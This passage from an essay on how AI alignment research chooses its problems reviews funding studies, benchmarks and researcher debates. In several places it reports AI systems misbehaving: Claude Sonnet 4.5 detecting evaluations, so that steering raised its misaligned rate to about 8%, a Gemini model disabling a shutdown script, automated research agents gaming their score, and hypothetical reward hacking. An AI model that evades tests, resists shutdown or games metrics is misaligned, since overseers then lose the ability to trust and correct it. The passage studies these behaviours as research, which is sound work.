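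A commenter called aysja thought the hard problems required a different quality, the willingness to remain confused for years. Einstein, for example, spent about ten years on one of his main questions before he had a theory. Wentworth replied that he valued physicists mainly because they know many mathematical tools, which let them notice when an unfamiliar problem resembles one they have met before. Both could be right, but their criteria would select different people.

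In the same discussion, a physics student who wanted to work on alignment worried that MATS would lead to streetlight research. Another researcher, Tsvi, agreed that the student would face social pressure to do such work, during the programme and after it. Kidd defended the mentoring but conceded that people had to write competitive grant applications too early in their careers. As the head of a training programme, he has little reason to exaggerate this problem, so his admission is better evidence than a theorist's complaint.

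Even people who share Wentworth's interest in theory disagreed with him. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, replied with a parody about a researcher called John who criticises work he hasn't followed closely.

### The opposite complaint

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, complained that hardly anyone was working on the core difficulties. His complaint resembled Wentworth's, but he thought many alignment researchers were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models. He was very sceptical of MIRI's work on decision theory and of Christiano's attempts to make progress with mathematical arguments. He saw alignment as a machine-learning problem and thought researchers needed experiments on current models that reproduced the difficulty of supervising superhuman ones.

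He also criticised the companies for training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method he expected to fail once people could no longer judge the answers. But he blamed the state of the field partly on its small size. He cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical researchers on AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning as a whole. Part of his remedy was for many more people to join the field.

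Aschenbrenner could have counted a theorist's switch to experiments in 2023 as progress, while Wentworth could have counted it as drift. One commenter on Wentworth's post sided with Aschenbrenner, calling agent foundations a castle in the clouds. The commenter thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment, and complained that theorists sometimes assumed an AI had infinite computing power or a sharp boundary between itself and the world. Someone else replied that machine-learning theory makes the same assumptions, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to drop the assumption of a boundary.

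Jacob Hilton, another alignment researcher, offers the explanation that the field learns as AI improves. He expects that if the risk is real, better AI systems will make it clearer, so people can see which research directions are worth pursuing. Theoretical ideas then become methods that researchers can test and that many people can work on at once. He thinks this has already begun.

In Hilton's account, better AI causes both the growth of the field and the move toward experiments. The two would then occur together even if growth had no effect on what people studied, so their timing is weak evidence that growth caused drift.

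### An interpretability team changes direction

Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He told Gao that researchers in that area would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if they had about ten times more time than he expected. So it also mattered to theorists when a leading interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up its most ambitious goal in December 2025. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the decision and described two cases that had changed his mind.

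The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out in nearly complete detail how they produce their answers. Someone might then be able to inspect a model and say for certain that it wasn't deceiving anyone.

The first case was the team's own research on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. A language model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron can help represent many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each pattern stands for one concept they can understand. They can score the method by how closely the sum matches the original activity and how few patterns it needs.

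The scores improved, but nobody on the team could say what a slightly smaller error would allow them to do. A perfect match would have been wonderful, but it seemed unrealistic. Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of the year.

The team then tried using sparse autoencoders for particular jobs. It had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from a few of the patterns would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better. Sparse autoencoders were useful for generating explanations that nobody had thought of.

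In the second case, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave outside them.

Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by steering the model, which means changing its internal activity while it runs. In Nanda's simplified account, they compared the activity produced by a prompt about being in a test with the activity produced by a prompt about talking to a real user. Each is a long list of numbers. If v is the difference between them and h is the model's activity during an evaluation, steering replaces h with

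h − cv

where c sets the strength of the change. With the change in place, the model seemed less inclined to treat the evaluation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction.

The model's rate of misbehavior in ordinary use may differ from 8 percent, because the difference v might include something besides suspicion of tests, and subtracting that could have made the model behave worse. Nanda's team thought this unlikely but agreed that researchers should check for it.

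The team now starts from a distant goal, such as making future models believe that nobody is testing them, and looks for a proxy task on today's models. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they check whether they have found anything that helps with a concrete task. They also try simple methods first. When a Gemini model disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and saw that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

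Gao defended the ambitious programme soon afterwards, speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He compared fully understanding a model to having a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer watch software run. A programmer without one prints out a few values and guesses at the fault, and may never suspect the assumption that is wrong. Similarly, researchers may be unable to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is honest or behaving well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Gao also argued that people who know why a method works on today's models are more likely to know whether it will work on later ones.

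One critic objected that no person could hold that much detail in mind, and that parts of a network sometimes compensate when researchers switch off a neighbouring part, which makes it hard to establish what any part does. The critic added that if Gao wanted only better answers to particular questions, his programme began to resemble the pragmatic one. The critic still wanted some people to pursue Gao's programme, because its results might be more likely to carry over to very different systems.

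### Drift or learning?

Nanda's team could name the findings that changed its mind, as one would expect if it had learned something. It is harder to tell whether its members had anything to gain from the change. They work for Google, which presumably values useful tools, but they denied trying to prove themselves useful to the company, and people outside the AI companies had already argued for a similar approach. In its account, the team doesn't mention the field's growth as a reason for the change.

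The findings are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders than against reverse-engineering. The team acknowledged that more ambitious goals might be achievable with more time and investment. It also thought human-level AI might arrive fairly soon, which made slow research less attractive. Its decision depended on that forecast as well as on the experiments, so someone who expected human-level AI to take 30 years could accept every result and still choose reverse-engineering.

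The old programme also showed the streetlight effect. Researchers had improved the match between an autoencoder's sum and the original activity, which was easy to measure, without knowing whether this helped. The team has replaced that measure with ones more clearly connected to a goal. This at least partly corrects the earlier problem, even though the new work is also easy to score.

The new measures could also fail. The team's example was a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score very well and still miss a model with a more careful strategy. The team advised researchers to keep looking for such faults in their own proxy tasks. A critic objected in April 2026 that nobody had answered the central question of how to tell when a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. A change that began as learning could therefore turn into drift without anyone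 noticing.

Another critic thought that researchers would find it hard to pursue both understanding and good scores. Suppose a method takes a month and reveals how a model represents dates, but a ten-minute method scores just as well on the proxy task. A team that judges methods only by their scores would drop the slower one and miss whatever else it might have revealed.

Ngo considered the team's approach more principled than much other safety research, but disliked that the team asked in advance how each project would help, since Newton could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics. Ngo feared that younger researchers would give up on fundamental progress without knowing what they had given up. Others replied that many people sincerely expect partial measures to prevent a catastrophe, and that almost all progress comes from such measures.

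### Is alignment nearly solved?

If existing alignment methods turn out to be enough, the people who worked on tractable problems chose well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in early 2026 that some researchers were close to believing that existing methods are enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

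Their optimism rests partly on how developers build language models. In 2019, prominent researchers still debated whether AI could ever understand human values. Models trained on huge amounts of human writing have since learned a good deal about those values. Progress has also been gradual, so developers can find a fault in one model and correct it in the next. Garriga-Alonso thinks progress will stay gradual because a new model costs so much and improves so slowly during training that it won't suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

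Other empirical researchers were more cautious. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for such oversight had worked better than he expected, but he also expected many things to break down once models far exceeded human ability.

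The optimists' evidence wouldn't do much to persuade Soares. He had complained in 2022 that people were taking comfort from language models' answers to moral questions, when training a model to answer them was no harder than training it to explain jokes. He thinks a system can understand what people value and still pursue something else. The optimists can fairly reply that his theory is hard to test if it predicts nothing unusual until the final jump in capabilities.

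*How hard a problem is alignment* reviews progress since 2022, when Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster. It dates much of the progress to the last four or five years, as the field grew and concentrated on language models. By that account, the field was most productive during the period that critics describe as drift. Soares would presumably count much less of the work as progress.

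### How many researchers agree?

These arguments explain why some researchers chose their problems and why others object, but they don't show how common either group is. Forum votes aren't much help either. Kwa noted that Wentworth's post had 328 points, and guessed that readers voted for it because it was provocative.

Surveys of researchers could give better evidence, but the best-known ones mostly asked about danger. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey that asked researchers in AI safety and governance how an existential catastrophe from AI might happen. Of the 135 researchers they invited, 75 (56 percent) responded. No scenario stood out as much more likely than the others, and respondents had little confidence in their answers. This is consistent with Kwa's point that researchers don't agree on what the core problem is.

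Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people working on long-term AI risk the same year and got 44 replies from about 117 invitations (38 percent). The median respondent saw a 20 percent chance that the future would lose most of its potential value because people had done too little technical safety research. The question was about the amount of research, so someone could give that answer and still be happy with the choice of topics.

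In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers. Most didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived. The company recruited volunteers through an open call, so there is no meaningful response rate, and it has an interest in the result because it promotes neglected approaches. Wentworth and Aschenbrenner, who wanted the field to move in opposite directions, could both have given that answer.

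A more useful survey would ask researchers what they would study if grants and publications didn't matter, then compare the answers with what they are studying now. It would also have to reach people who have left the field. A survey of current researchers would miss Alice because she gave up on a hard problem, and might miss Garriga-Alonso because he thinks he is no longer needed on the hard problems.

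## What funders and field leaders do, and whether it works

If researchers choose their topics partly to win grants, a funder should be able to pay them to study something else. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much this costs in American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own projects, but it also sets aside money for scientists to compete for on narrow topics, such as children's brain tumours.

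### The price of a new topic

Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared each scientist's earlier work with the aims of each competition and looked at who entered. A typical competition offered $2–3 million. When a scientist doesn't enter a $3 million competition because the topic is too far from her own, her decision gives some idea of how much money she would want to change topics. From many such decisions, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change her work by 30 percent. Changes of that size are common, but none of NIH's usual grants pays nearly that much.

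An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), measured change on a different scale. In that version, a change of one standard deviation, which Myers called qualitatively small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

Scientists cared much more about how close a topic was to their own work than about how much money was offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to the topic affected a scientist's chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

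NIH's targeted grants changed what the winners studied. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers thinks targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost, because the scientists who pursued them were more productive.

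These prices are for biomedical scientists who have spent years training and building a laboratory. A graduate student in AI safety has less to give up, so a smaller grant should persuade her to switch topics. But the finding about similarity probably applies to AI safety too. A security specialist can start attacking chatbots with little change to her work, but she would have to learn a new subject to work on agent foundations. If a funder offers the same grant for both, she will probably apply for the first. A funder with no preference for measurable topics could therefore still fund mostly those, because more of the available people already work on similar problems.

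Myers was surprised that almost no major science funder pays researchers simply to change direction. AI safety is an exception because Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, has offered grants for career transitions. These grants pay for a few months of study rather than a finished paper, so they should help people who are far from the subject. But they don't determine which part of the subject those people move into.

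### Time to fail

A funder can also leave the topic open and change how it judges people. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints a scientist for five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets the scientist change projects. Anyone it drops gets about two more years of support. NIH grants last about five years or less, pay for a particular project, and are hard to renew if the project fails.

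The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. It gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group and compared how each group's output changed over time. The HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by about 39 percent and nearly doubled the number of papers in the top 1 percent by citations. HHMI scientists also published about 35 percent more flops, papers that did worse than their least-cited earlier work. The extra flops are a good sign, because people who take more risks should fail more often. The HHMI scientists' papers also moved further from their own previous topics.

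HHMI chooses people it expects to do great work, and it may have seen promise that the study's data didn't capture. It also gives them a lot of money and prestige, so the effect can't all be due to patience. The blog Nintil calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. It adds that Azoulay himself doesn't know how well the model would work beyond HHMI's narrow elite.

The result is encouraging for theorists, who often have nothing to show after a year. The junior alignment researcher described in the last section kept trying to produce papers because short grants required visible progress. Some grants are longer, such as the Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships, which fund five years of a PhD on existential safety. But most of HHMI's scientists already had university posts, while a PhD student will need a job when the fellowship ends. If employers count papers,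 she may start producing them as early as her second year.

### Ninety-six million dollars for neglected proteins

NIH's Illuminating the Druggable Genome programme was a direct attempt to undo a streetlight effect. Sharma (2024) reported in *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program* that more than 4,500 human proteins might bind drug-like molecules, while existing medicines act on only a few hundred. The programme began in 2014 with a $25.5 million pilot, and NIH spent another $71 million on the main phase, which ended in 2023. It focused on three protein families that already included many drug targets, and chose members with few or no publications and no standard NIH research grant.

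Money alone might not have been enough to get neglected proteins studied. Oprea, Jan and colleagues (2018), in *Far away from the lamppost*, described a "catch 22" in which funders mostly support work on genes that scientists already know a lot about, so the others stay unknown. The programme, which several of these researchers helped to run, therefore also made neglected proteins easier to study. The NIH Common Fund's *The Illuminating the Druggable Genome program developed resources* lists what the programme built, including a database that combines over 80 sources, chemical probes for testing what a protein does, and mice with particular genes switched off.

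The programme also made 98 small awards for first studies of particular proteins. By the final report, these had covered more than 120 proteins and led to more than 60 papers. One team, which found that the protein RIOK3 plays a part in inflammation, is now working with a company on a treatment for a form of lupus.

It is less clear whether other scientists followed. Sharma reports increased interest in the three families and leaves the programme's awardees out of the publication counts, which is sensible because the aim was to attract scientists it wasn't paying. But the report doesn't compare the chosen proteins with equally neglected ones from other families, which may have become more popular too.

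The distribution of scientists' attention across all human proteins hardly changed between 2013 and 2022. In *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured how unequal it was with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The coefficient would be 0 if every protein got the same attention and close to 1 if a single protein got all of it. It was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The proteins that had received the most attention by 2013 also tended to gain the most afterwards, with a correlation of 0.94.

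This is a harsh test of the programme, because Phan and colleagues counted all the literature up to each date. About half of what they had counted by 2022 had already appeared by 2013, so the programme could not have changed it. If the ranking of proteins stayed about the same, the newer literature alone would have a coefficient of roughly 0.83, which is a slightly bigger improvement but still an extremely unequal distribution. The programme also covered only part of three families, so it could have succeeded there without much effect on the total.

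The tools may matter more than the awards. Dunham notes that scientists studying a single gene tend to pick a less familiar one if they are following up a survey of the whole genome. A survey gives them a reason to look at a gene that nobody has written about. AI safety theorists would have trouble copying this, because nobody knows what the equivalent of a chemical probe would be for a question about the goals of future machines.

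### Calls for neglected work

AI safety funders have used targeted calls too. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million over five months. Most areas were experimental, such as attacks on models, deceptive behaviour and interpretability, but the list also included conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, and theoretical research on what neural networks tend to learn.

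Naming a neglected problem in such a list doesn't guarantee that good researchers will apply to work on it. If Myers's results apply here, most applications will come from people whose current work is close to one of the areas, and far more people run experiments on language models than think about moonshots. The funder could correct for this by reserving some of the money for the neglected areas, but it would then have to accept weaker proposals there, or at least proposals that its reviewers found less convincing.

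For its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute broke alignment into questions for people in other fields, including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. The project launched in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute announced about 60 projects in eight countries and planned a second round for that summer.

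Debate, the method that Wentworth's imaginary Bob works on, is an example of such a translation. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares it with ideas from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single answer and its supporting evidence can check problems in a class called NP, where a correct solution is quick to verify. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and, most theorists believe, much harder problems. A complexity theorist can try to improve on this result without studying chatbots.

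That makes it easier for her to switch, but the result assumes perfect debaters. Real models make mistakes, and a dishonest one may be able to hide a flaw in its argument that an honest one can't find in time. A theorist could publish a better theorem about perfect debaters without making real debates any safer. The institute has asked for work on such gaps, and whether the grants produce it will depend on which theorems people choose to prove.

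Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced a $10 million programme of 27 projects on the science of AI safety in February 2025. The charity wanted to know why safety methods work and whether they will keep working. In 2026 it put out a further call for research on measurements that carry over to new situations and on overseeing systems more capable than people. This is meant to improve the proxy tasks themselves, so it could help even if researchers keep their preference for scores.

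### A prize for an unsolved problem

A prize can attract people who would never apply for a grant. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Wentworth's Alice had failed to solve.

ARC illustrated the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know this, so people would like to train a second part of the system, called a reporter, to tell them. They can train the reporter on easy cases where they know the truth. But it could learn to say either what the AI knows or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both behaviors would score perfectly in training, and they differ only when the camera is wrong, which is when people need the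 answer.

ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, which an experiment couldn't test, so it used counterexamples. Someone proposed a way to train the reporter, and the judges tried to describe a possible AI for which it would fail. A proposal could win a prize by surviving all the counterexamples ARC had already published, even if the judges then thought of a new one.

The contest brought in 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, which was no surprise after only a few weeks, but the contest showed that a funder can judge progress on a conceptual problem without a benchmark. To do so, the judges had to read every proposal and understand it well enough to find how it could fail. With 20,000 entries, ARC would have needed many more judges as good as its own researchers,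 or a cruder test.

A prize also pays only after the work is done, so people without savings may not be able to spend a year on it. ARC's contest lasted weeks, and some participants surely returned to their previous work afterward. The number of proposals doesn't measure how many people kept working on the problem, which is what people worried about drift would most want to know.

### Somewhere for theorists to go

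Conferences that mainly accept experiments give theorists little reason to attend. ILIAD, the alignment theory conference, first met in Berkeley in August 2024 with over a hundred researchers, and returned in August 2025. Participants largely set the programme themselves, so they could present unfinished ideas.

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has run summer fellowships since 2022. They last about three months and pair alignment mentors with researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour, such as biology, neuroscience and economics. Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, recruits mathematicians and physicists to study how neural networks develop during training. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that explains why some solutions are easier for a network to reach than others. Physicists can apply what they know about phase transitions to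 this work, so the change of topic is smaller than it looks.

The British agency ARIA has made the largest single investment in mathematical approaches to AI safety. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to combine mathematical models of the world with proofs that an AI system's actions stay within agreed limits. Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough for such proofs to mean much. It may be possible for a power grid, but a proof about the grid won't help if the danger comes from what the AI system tells the grid's operators.

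These efforts bring in the sort of people Wentworth wanted, but those people don't necessarily work on his problems. Much of Timaeus's work, for example, consists of experiments on real networks. That could be specialisation or drift, depending on whether the mathematics ends up helping researchers understand more capable systems. Separate venues are also risky, because theorists who review only each other's work can decide what counts as progress without convincing anybody else, and a student who trains there may find it harder to get a job elsewhere.

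Theoretical research also depends on a few organisations. MIRI employed several of the best-known agent foundations researchers until 2024, when it stopped supporting that team and turned mainly to public communication and policy. A small field can lose much of its theoretical work through one such decision, even while new conferences are opening.

### Making problems measurable on purpose

Other leaders did the opposite and looked for safety problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on, because otherwise hardly anyone would work on safety.

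*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described accidents that an imaginary cleaning robot might cause. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or switch off its camera so that it never sees any mess. Amodei and colleagues turned such accidents into five research problems and suggested experiments for each. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues built some of these experiments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small computer games. In one game, an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The agent's reward is the same whether or not it pushes the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck for good. A second score, hidden from the agent, is lower if the box ends up in the corner. Standard learning agents earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden scores.

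The hidden score is useful for studying Goodhart's law because it shows how far the proxy has moved from what the designers wanted. But it works only in a world small enough for them to write down what they wanted.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, included measurement in his advice on choosing problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research programme for the machine-learning community, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) advised researchers on how to judge whether their work would reduce extreme risks. Both treat a benchmark as a sign that a problem is tractable. Once a problem has one, thousands of researchers know what counts as improvement and can compare their methods. The center later ran SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. ARC paid out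 a similar amount for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, but the SafeBench winners produced tests that other people could keep using.

This policy probably helped safety research become respectable. *Concrete Problems* has thousands of citations, and its authors came from Google, OpenAI and leading universities. But safety papers became common at the big conferences only after chatbots became widespread, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from making the problems concrete. If the field had kept to philosophical essays until ChatGPT appeared, the same boom might still have happened, a little later.

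The clearest technical gain came from work on human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, without anyone having to define the move. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots follow instructions. Supporters can point to this as a case where work on a safety problem led to an experiment and then to a method in everyday use. Critics reply that the method also made chatbots much more useful and so hastened the race to build stronger ones.

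### What a benchmark leaves out

Research on adversarial examples shows how a well-defined problem can drift from its purpose. Researchers usually assumed that an attacker could change every pixel of a picture, but only by a tiny amount, which made attacks easy to compare. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) pointed out that few real attackers would face that limit. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it or add a border, because it doesn't have to look identical to the original. A defence against tiny changes might not stop either.

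Ethics researchers made a similar complaint about *Concrete Problems*. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe used real accidents to argue that technical definitions leave out much of what goes wrong, such as how a company deploys a system and who has the power to object to it.

The most systematic criticism came from Hendrycks's own group. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They took dozens of language models and collected their results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined each model's results into one capability score,

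capability = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

where each b is the model's result on one test, adjusted so that all the tests have the same average and spread. A standard method called principal component analysis chooses the weights, w, so that the single score captures as much as possible of the difference between models. It captured about three quarters of it.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore raise both scores by building a more capable model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

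Suppose a new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 65 for the previous model, but other equally capable models usually score 78. Only 2 of the 15 points gained are evidence that anyone made the model more truthful than expected for its ability.

The results varied a good deal between benchmarks. Several tests of social bias were only weakly related to capability, so some of the work that safety theorists call a side issue passes this check more easily than tests of truthfulness do. As one would expect, stronger models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

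A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If models really become more truthful as they become more capable, that is good news, though it also means truthfulness needs fewer safety researchers. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation and look for measures that don't simply rise with capability. That is worth doing, but a low correlation isn't enough to make a measure relevant, since even the number of letters in a model's name would probably have a low correlation with capability.

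### Automated researchers

If AI systems can do research, they could make up for the shortage of people willing to work on hard problems. They could also make the imbalance much worse, because developers can most easily train and evaluate them on tasks that can be scored.

A field might have 100 researchers, with 80 on experiments and 20 on theory. If automated assistants made the experimenters ten times as productive and the theorists one and a half times as productive, the field would do as much experimental work as 800 people used to and as much theory as 30. Theory would have grown by half, but its share of the work would have fallen from 20 percent to under 4. This is dilution, and it might do no harm. It would become drift if funders and students saw so many experimental results that they decided theory wasn't worth funding or studying. But if experiments became so easy that nobody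 needed to be good at them, people might move into theory because it was the work still left to do.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) gives an idea of what the systems can already do with a clear score. Nine copies of Claude worked on training a strong model with help from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers,

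(S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak teacher's result, C is what the strong model could achieve with correct training data, and S is what it achieved with the weak teacher. If W is 60 percent, C is 90 and S is 81, the method has recovered 0.7 of the gap. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The agents reached 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

But the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model, and some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The same things have happened with many benchmarks used by human researchers, but here they took only a few days. The researchers could catch these problems because they knew what the score was supposed to measure and had another model to test the method on.

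In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers worked on ten target failures. Ten targets make a broader test than one, since a trick that exploits a single score may not help with the others. However, somebody has to name a failure before a system can work on it. Even complete success on such a list would not settle the disagreement between theorists and experimenters over whether it includes the failures that matter most.

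In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates alignment work that experiments can check from conceptual work, which people can assess only by thinking about the arguments. He is more hopeful about automating the experimental work first. For example, researchers can test an AI system's claim that a method makes models more honest, but they may have no way to test its claim that no method of a certain kind will ever work on a superintelligence and would have to judge the argument itself.

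People are often bad at judging whether an argument is sound. An AI system that learns to please its readers could produce persuasive but wrong arguments, and one with its own goals could do so deliberately. Human theorists can also be persuasive and wrong, but they write more slowly. A panel that needs a day for each paper can review 200 a year, while a thousand AI agents might write that many in an hour.

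Carlsmith sees some hope of automating conceptual work. Automated experimental research might first produce better ways to check whether a system is honest, and people could then rely more on that system's arguments. Systems could also search each other's arguments for mistakes, much as ARC's judges searched for counterexamples. A single good counterexample is often easier to check than a long argument. This plan starts with measurable work for a reason theorists could accept. It would fail if developers stopped after the first step because the experimental results looked good enough, or if they needed conceptual answers before better checks were ready.

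### Which of these has anyone evaluated?

Myers's study and the HHMI study are real evaluations of funding because they compare recipients with similar people who didn't get the money. The programme on neglected proteins has good records of what it paid for, but the evidence on whether other scientists followed is weak.

The AI safety efforts mostly report what they funded and who took part. MATS also tracks its participants, and around four in five of those who answered a 2024 survey were working on AI safety. Many of them would probably have done so without the programme, because they already wanted to work on safety when they applied. The figure also doesn't show which problems they chose. ARC published its winning ideas but not what the 197 entrants did next. To measure its effect, ILIAD would have to find out what its participants would have worked on if they hadn't attended.

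Ren and colleagues tested the benchmarks, but not the policy of building them. Evaluating the policy would require comparing safety topics that got a benchmark with similar topics that didn't, to see which researchers moved into each and whether any of their findings held up on later models.

The Alignment Project could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. It presumably has reviewers' scores for both the proposals it funded and those it rejected. The institute could take the applicants just above and just below the cutoff and compare what they publish until about 2031, since the effects Myers found lasted four to five years. People who don't know which applicants were funded could then judge how closely each paper addresses the problem the institute had named. A funder that wanted to know even more could choose by lottery among proposals with nearly equal scores. It would give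 up almost nothing in quality if its reviewers can't tell which of those proposals are better.
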